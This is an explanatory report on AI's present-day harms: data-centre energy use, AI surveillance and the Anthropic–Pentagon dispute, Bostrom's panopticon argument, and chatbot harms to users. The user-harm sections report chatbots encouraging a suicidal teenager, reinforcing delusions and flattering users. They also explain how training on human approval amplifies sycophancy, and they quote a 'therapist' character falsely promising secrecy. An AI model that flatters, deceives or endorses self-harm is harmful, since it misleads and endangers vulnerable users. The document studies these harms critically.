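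The philosopher Paul Schütze objects to this whole outlook in *The Impacts of AI Futurism* (2024). By "AI futurism" he means an ideology so fixed on AI and technical progress that its followers lose sight of present dangers, above all the climate crisis. Measuring AI's electricity use would miss this harm, because it affects what people choose to work on and vote for. The idea fits Schmidt, who concluded that we should build more because we will miss the climate targets, without considering whether we should try harder to meet them.

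The companies seem to be aware of the climate problem but to have put AI first. They bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. Over roughly the first five years of their climate pledges, however, emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google and more than 60% at Meta.

### The energy it takes to train a human

Sam Altman of OpenAI offered a different defence in India in February 2026. He said that people complain about the energy it takes to train an AI model, but that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human", including some twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a trained person uses to answer it. He accepted that it was reasonable to worry about AI's total energy use.

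He has a point on his own terms. Somebody who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, so a ChatGPT answer at 0.34 watt-hours uses what a human body burns in about ten seconds, and hardly anyone can write a decent paragraph in that time. Twenty years of food comes to about 20,000 kilowatt-hours, so the electricity used by AI-focused data centres in 2025 equals the food energy that about 7.5 million people take in from birth to the age of twenty. Growing, shipping and cooking food also takes considerable energy, so a full comparison favours AI more.

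But when a company replaces a copywriter with a chatbot, the copywriter still eats, and the data centre uses electricity on top of that. An AI answer saves energy only if it replaces an activity that would otherwise have used energy, such as heating an office or making a journey. Altman's comparison would show a real saving only if there were fewer people to feed, which he was not proposing.

It also treats a childhood as a production cost. Parents don't feed a child for twenty years to get answers out of them, and most would think the food well spent even if the child never answered a question. A model that nobody used would be a waste of electricity, unless it had experiences of its own that mattered.

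## What harm does AI surveillance do, and why do some propose it as a safeguard?

Economists can estimate how many deaths a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody has a comparable figure for surveillance. A death toll would also leave out most of the harm surveillance does.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants watching 16 million people, roughly one watcher for every 60 citizens. AI can now do much of that work. A facial-recognition program turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the most similar lists. Other software combines records that reveal little separately. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone data covering 15 months.

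Language models can do the reading that surveillance requires. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments. It guessed facts such as the writer's location, income and sex with about 85% accuracy, at around a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Models have improved greatly since then. Employers also use such tools on their workers, and some critics say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from this surveillance.

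### Mistaken matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. He had nothing to do with the theft. Facial recognition software had matched a poor security-camera image with his old driving-licence photograph. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

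The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Eight is a minimum, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. But even several times that number would be a tiny share of the millions of arrests US police make each year.

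In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs. Many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the most accurate algorithms showed little difference.

Facial recognition can also work well. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The cameras led to 962 arrests, a benefit to weigh against the harm. More than a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls.

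London's cameras compare each face with a watchlist of wanted people, and the risk of a false match grows with the length of the list. Suppose a program checks faces against 10,000 people and makes one false match for every 100,000 faces. The same program with the same settings would make about one false match for every five faces if it checked them against 200 million photographs. Operators can require a closer match, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for.

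Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) scan people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that draws on roughly 200 million images. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. According to a government document it later published, people could not refuse a scan and the photographs would be kept for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had stated that agents could treat a match as definitive and ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate. Illinois and Chicago, which sued the government in January 2026, said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. ICE has also paid the data company Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which combines records on people the agency may deport.

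### Surveillance that makes no mistakes

Better facial recognition software would have spared Robert Williams his wrongful arrest, but it would not help people who change their behaviour because they think someone is watching, and it might make them more cautious.

In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months, before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence was collecting. Views fell suddenly by nearly 30%, and the long-term trend turned from growth to decline. Reading about terrorism is legal, and most of these readers were presumably students or just curious. A before-and-after study can't rule out every other cause, but Penney found no similar drop in his comparison groups of articles.

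In an experiment published the same year, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors what people do online. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they believed most others rejected, especially if they considered the monitoring justified. Both studies predate today's AI, but they concern the belief that someone might be watching, and that belief is more reasonable now that software can read everything.

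The best evidence on governments that use AI against dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

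It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. The economists used the weather to test this, since people protest more on fine days. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The economists acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, but it is better than a simple comparison of the two kinds of place, because local officials can't choose the weather. They also found that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, so spending on repression helped to fund innovation.

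The record since those purchases is mixed. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic controls, and police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of them. But protests have continued, and Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted nearly 1,400 in China in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. Most were about issues such as unpaid wages and unfinished homes. Surveillance may be better at preventing a national movement than a local protest, but a count of protests isn't enough to establish that.

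### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought publicly over AI surveillance. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military and intelligence agencies. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

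The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two sides disagreed over what the law already allows. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI can combine these scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale. De Montjoye's result suggests that he was right about how revealing such records are. A promise to stay within the law therefore doesn't protect people from surveillance that the law does not yet prohibit.

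The government also had a serious argument. According to the legal news site Lawfare, it said it feared that a company could endanger soldiers and civilians by building hidden restrictions into its models to carry out its private view of morality. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. Anthropic's limit was also narrow. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the refusal did little for people outside the United States.

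On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials then cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

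Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the results so far conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will rehear it, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

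Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither required a judge to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. It did not weigh the interests of the people the government might watch.

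### Why the harm is hard to weigh

Suppose a city installs a camera system that never misidentifies anyone and that no officer ever abuses. A nurse who would have gone to a meeting about conditions at her hospital stays home because she doesn't want her attendance on file. She is less free than she was, and the meeting has lost a participant, even though nobody has arrested or injured her and she might not describe herself as harmed.

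The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people lack freedom whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, surveillance does harm by giving one group power over another, even before anyone uses that power. A government that could read every message but had so far chosen not to would already have changed its relationship with journalists, opposition parties and judges.

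Economists sometimes value intangible goods by asking what people would pay for them, but that method works badly for privacy. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that many MIT students would hand over their friends' email addresses in return for pizza. The students' choice is poor evidence of what privacy is worth, because the friends had no say and got nothing in return. Much of the harm of surveillance likewise falls on people other than the one who gives up the data, including readers of a newspaper that can no longer find sources.

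The harm is still finite. Most people accept cameras in airports, and a city may reasonably decide that catching violent men is worth some loss of anonymity. Some people would say mass surveillance violates a side constraint, a rule against treating people in certain ways even for a greater good, but it can count heavily as a harm even if it doesn't. Surveillance can also weaken political opposition to itself in a way that pollution does not. Gas turbines in Memphis pollute the air, but their exhaust can't be used to identify the residents who organise against them, as surveillance can.

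### Bostrom's black ball

Bostrom makes the most developed argument for very extensive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But in 1933 nobody knew that building one would be hard. If a student could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and the survivors would have lived under frequent police raids and constant monitoring. Today he worries most about engineered diseases.

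The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

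Bostrom calls the few destroyers the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Threats of punishment won't stop them. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number required is equally likely to be any power of ten, the risk grows with the logarithm of the number of would-be attackers. The logarithm of 8,200 is 3.91 and that of 4,100 is 3.61, so halving the group lowers the risk by about 8%.

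The remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers.

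He calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could watch everybody for less than 1% of its output. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, a little under 1% of today's output. He adds that this surveillance might save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

The larger harm may come from false alarms. Suppose the AI wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand as a plotter. It would still flag 8.2 million innocent people, a thousand for each of the 8,200 real plotters. Bostrom guesses that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This imaginary system would lead to ten times as many being locked up unless the officers could quickly clear most of them. It is also far more accurate than anything available for judging intentions.

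### Does Bostrom want this?

Bostrom takes seriously the idea that everyone should wear a freedom tag for life, but his paper stops short of proposing it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he considers them well known, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. Rupert Read, a philosopher who writes about climate change, first took the tag for a rhetorical device, but then concluded in The Conversation that Bostrom "means it quite seriously" and was proposing it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, described Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but after a reader objected, the essayist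 admitted to having been a little sloppy.

Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. The world might therefore have to build one in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. But he adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

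*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technology need not keep advancing. The first objection is limited because Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. However, he gives no data for his figure of one in a million, and if the true number were close to zero, the case for watching everybody would fail. The second objection is stronger, since Bostrom himself favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also lists narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. These would protect against fewer threats than mass surveillance, but would not require anyone to wear a camera.

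His argument gives almost no support to the surveillance that exists now. It supports the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as killing a city's population, and supports other powers only if they help with that. Scanning faces in Chicago for immigration enforcement meets neither condition, because the public is divided over such enforcement and the scans do nothing to stop someone from engineering a virus.

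### A tyranny that never ends

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the opposition organised, soldiers refused to shoot or a foreign army arrived. East Germany was one of the most closely watched countries in history, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and within a year the country no longer existed. Surveillance alone didn't save the regime, partly because it still depended on people who could disobey.

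AI could free a totalitarian government from relying on people to watch its population. Software doesn't get tired or sympathise with protesters, and it could watch the soldiers too. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that new technology combined with a world government, which would have no foreign rivals, might make totalitarian rule last. He estimated a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian state will arise within the next thousand years and survive for at least another thousand. He more or less admits that this is a guess, but he made it before AI could read everyone's messages.

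Bostrom shares some of this fear. He writes that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress". His 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive global regime, which might not kill anyone but would do lasting damage.

This matters for the claim that the size of the future justifies surveillance. Let V be the value of a good cosmic future. Suppose surveillance reduces the chance of losing that future to a disaster by p, but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by q, and that tyranny would destroy a share L of the value. Counting only the far future, surveillance is worth having if

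pV > qLV, which simplifies to p > qL.

The size of the future doesn't help decide whether to build a system of mass AI surveillance, because making the future a trillion times larger raises the stakes of building it and of not building it equally.

Concern for the far future may even favour leaving the panopticon unbuilt. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that surveillance cuts the chance of a devastating attack from 10% to 2%, and that one attack in twenty would end civilisation for good. Then p, the cut in the chance of permanent collapse, is 0.4%. If surveillance also raises the chance of permanent tyranny by one percentage point, and tyranny would destroy half the future's value, the expected loss, qL, is 0.5%. The far future would be slightly worse off. But an attack that killed 15%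 of humanity would kill 1.2 billion people, so an eight-point cut in the risk would save almost 100 million lives on average. With these numbers, the best case for the panopticon is that it would protect people alive now or soon.

Different guesses would reverse the result, which depends heavily on whether anyone can keep q small. Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent parties must all give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. Cryptography could enforce part of this, but it can't stop a government from punishing a party that refuses. Anthropic was a contracted supplier rather than one of these parties, but it refused to permit one kind of surveillance, and the government moved to blacklist it the next day.

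## How have AI systems harmed their users, and how strong is the evidence?

Unlike Robert Williams, who never chose to use the software that led to his arrest, some people have come to harm through AI they chose to use. They often turned to it because they were lonely or in distress. Some killed themselves after months of conversation with a chatbot. Others sank into delusions that a chatbot kept endorsing, came to depend on it, or told it secrets that are now part of a bankruptcy sale. Court files describe such cases in painful detail, but it is much harder to establish whether the chatbots caused the harm, and how often.

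### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and grew attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. In their last exchange, he wrote that he would come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to.

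That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, with a program that "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even as a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he began using it. Google was a defendant because the founders had worked on chatbots there before leaving to start the company. Google later rehired both, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

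The company's main defence was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Courts have long refused to hold publishers and film-makers liable when somebody kills himself after reading a book or watching a film, and the company said the same rule should apply to a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. She also ruled that the app was a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in its design but not over ideas expressed within it.

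*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no higher court decided who was right and no jury heard the evidence. The defendants settled four other cases too, as Clare Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement is weak evidence about causation, because companies settle to avoid publicity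 as well as to avoid losing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot gave him detailed help with his plan. According to the lawsuit, as described in Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT discouraged him from doing so. His parents also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations.

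In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that it had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a program can give out a helpline number a hundred times and then give a dangerous answer. OpenAI described this kind of failure in *Helping people when they need it most* and said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. The boy's history doesn't settle much either, because it makes it more likely both that he would have died anyway and that a bad reply would do him serious harm.

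The Raines asked for a jury trial, and no verdict had been reported by early December 2026. In June a mother sued over the death of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT that night (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. The states' complaints are closer to one accusation than to eight separate ones because they share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

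Lawsuits are a skewed sample, because lawyers pick the worst transcripts and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. The suits are good evidence that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to people in crisis, but poor evidence of how often anyone dies as a result.

### More than a million people a week

The best-known figures on frequency come from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one group.

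ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The sums are

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania.

If the percentages stayed the same, a billion weekly users would mean 1.5 million and 700,000.

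These are counts of people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the reason, so they could be this high even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody's mind. Over 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a typical year. If each of them spent five or six weeks planning, roughly 0.15% would be planning in any given week, the same share that OpenAI found. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia and one in 200 has bipolar disorder, so it would be odd if fewer than one user in 1,400 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

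The detector's counts also include some false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even accurate software can flag more people wrongly than correctly when true cases are rare, as with the search for plotters in Bostrom's panopticon.

Deaths are even harder to interpret. About 720,000 people worldwide kill themselves each year, or nine in every 100,000. At that rate, there would be about 70,000 suicides a year among 800 million chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be about 700 deaths a year, which wouldn't be visible in national statistics. So I don't think anyone knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

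### Why a chatbot learns to agree

There is, however, a good explanation of how a chatbot can end up endorsing a despairing or deluded person's beliefs. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

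P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Say that people choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55% of the time. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which looks harmless. But in the standard form of this training, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1 the odds rise 7.4-fold, and a chatbot that used to flatter half the time would do it 88% of the time. A slight human weakness has become the normal output of the machine. (The 55% is invented. The amplification is real.)

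Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined a set of human comparisons used for such training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI ran something close to an accidental test when it updated GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said the extra reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

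This mechanism doesn't explain every case. A character in a role-play app stays in its role partly because the user wants it to, and some dangerous replies are filter failures. But it means a company can cause this kind of harm without anyone there intending it, by giving people more of what they click on.

### What the experiments found

In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers picked posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models still took the writer's side in about half of them.

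The researchers then ran experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly gave participants either a flattering version or a less flattering one. After a single conversation, those with the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that flattery caused the difference, but the experiments concerned quarrels and apologies, and it would be unethical to run a similar one with suicidal teenagers.

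In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published the most cited trial on emotional dependence. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). These assignments made little difference, and the early advantages of voice faded among heavy users. The result that made headlines was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

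That result is only a correlation. Participants were randomly assigned a voice and a topic, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT makes the average person lonelier.

Stronger evidence comes from a set of British trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, released in December 2025, that involved about 3,500 people. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was and randomly assigned people to the different versions. The more relationship-seeking versions increased attachment over time. People wanted more emotional conversation, but a month of it produced no detectable improvement in their psychological health.

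A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built and trained on dialogues written by experts, found a large benefit. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, gave 106 the chatbot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. On average, symptoms fell by 51% in users with depression, 31% in those with anxiety and 19% in those with eating concerns, clearly more than among people on the waiting list.

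People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the gain may come from hope and attention. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, and the team excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, who are the people the lawsuits are about. Still, I find it hard to conclude from this trial that talking to a machine about one's feelings is bad in itself. A companion app that a company has tuned to keep people talking is a different product, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other.

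### Delusions

No trials have tested whether chatbots worsen delusions, so the evidence consists of case reports and patient records. One man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In early 2026, Danish psychiatrists reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found a few dozen whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, most often by making delusions worse. That could be a serious undercount, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots, but it could also include people who would have become just as ill without one.

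A January 2026 study by Sharma and others at Anthropic and the University of Toronto gives some idea of scale. They used software to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a belief in a conspiracy against them. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others. If that holds generally, user approval is a less reliable guide in these conversations than in most, and a company that trains its models on approval will be using the wrong signal.

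OpenAI's own tests suggest that a model's design greatly affects how well it handles mental-health conversations. In deliberately difficult ones, the company's automated grading found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a satisfactory reply only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 39% fewer bad answers in such conversations. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across all the tests. Neither result measures whether any patient got better.

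### Character.AI puts its users' chats up for sale

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and the company keeps a record. In 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because users had ticked a box that made them discoverable, probably without understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the option.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits presumably contributed to the bankruptcy, though it isn't clear how much.

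In November, Character.AI chose a first bidder for its app and user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash under an agreement that put no limits on how it could use the data or pass it on, as Joshua Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

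The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to sell Character.AI users' private chats in a bankruptcy auction. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The sale also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Yet Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When consumer groups tested one "therapist" character, it replied that anything they shared would stay between the two of them and added "That's a promise", according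 to Bryan Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court still had to approve the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to close it around the end of the month.

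The exclusion of children's accounts is a real gain for the states, but it has gaps. A girl who confided in a character at 15 may be 18 by now and would count as an adult. So would children who lied about their age when they signed up. The states had asked the court to exclude all chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age today. The sale still includes about 19 million American accounts, and its price works out to roughly $1.70 per account, which also covers the app, the brand and the AI models.

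Character.AI disputes that this is a sale of data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the app running and users will keep their chat histories. The distinction is fair, and most users may prefer the sale to losing their characters. Nobody has shown so far that the sale has harmed anyone. But people's most private conversations will belong to a firm they have never heard of, protected largely by that firm's stated commitment to high privacy standards.

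### Victims with names

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are known individuals, with parents and chat transcripts, while nobody will ever be able to name the people who die from a particular data centre's carbon dioxide emissions. This doesn't make their deaths worse than a death from heat in 2060, but it does affect who could have prevented them. A power company can't warn the individuals its emissions will kill. If the Raines are right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI's software had identified Adam as being at risk while he was still alive.

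The companies also offered these products to the people they harmed, or may have harmed, and a 14-year-old can hardly have consented to the risk. In a 2023 interview that Garcia (2025) cited in her testimony to the US Senate, Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer said that a company building an AI doctor has to be very careful about false information, but can launch an AI friend quickly because a friend is just entertainment and makes things up. Users went on to talk to these products about wanting to die, which is a more serious use than the entertainment he described.

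Some of the remedies were available all along. In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Lauren Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that its update that October cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. Neither step required anyone to stop building more capable AI, so it is hard to see how taking them two years earlier would have set back a cosmic future.

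In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about effects that could last for centuries and touch "billions yet to be born" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They then wrote that today's children will "grow up and grow old in the shadow of your choices".

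## How does the arithmetic of the far future make present harms look small?

The attorneys general mentioned billions of unborn people to argue for protecting children from chatbots today. Longtermist philosophers also count the unborn, but they look much further ahead and get far larger numbers. A year of emissions from 60 planned data centres might kill 22,900 people, which can look negligible beside those numbers.

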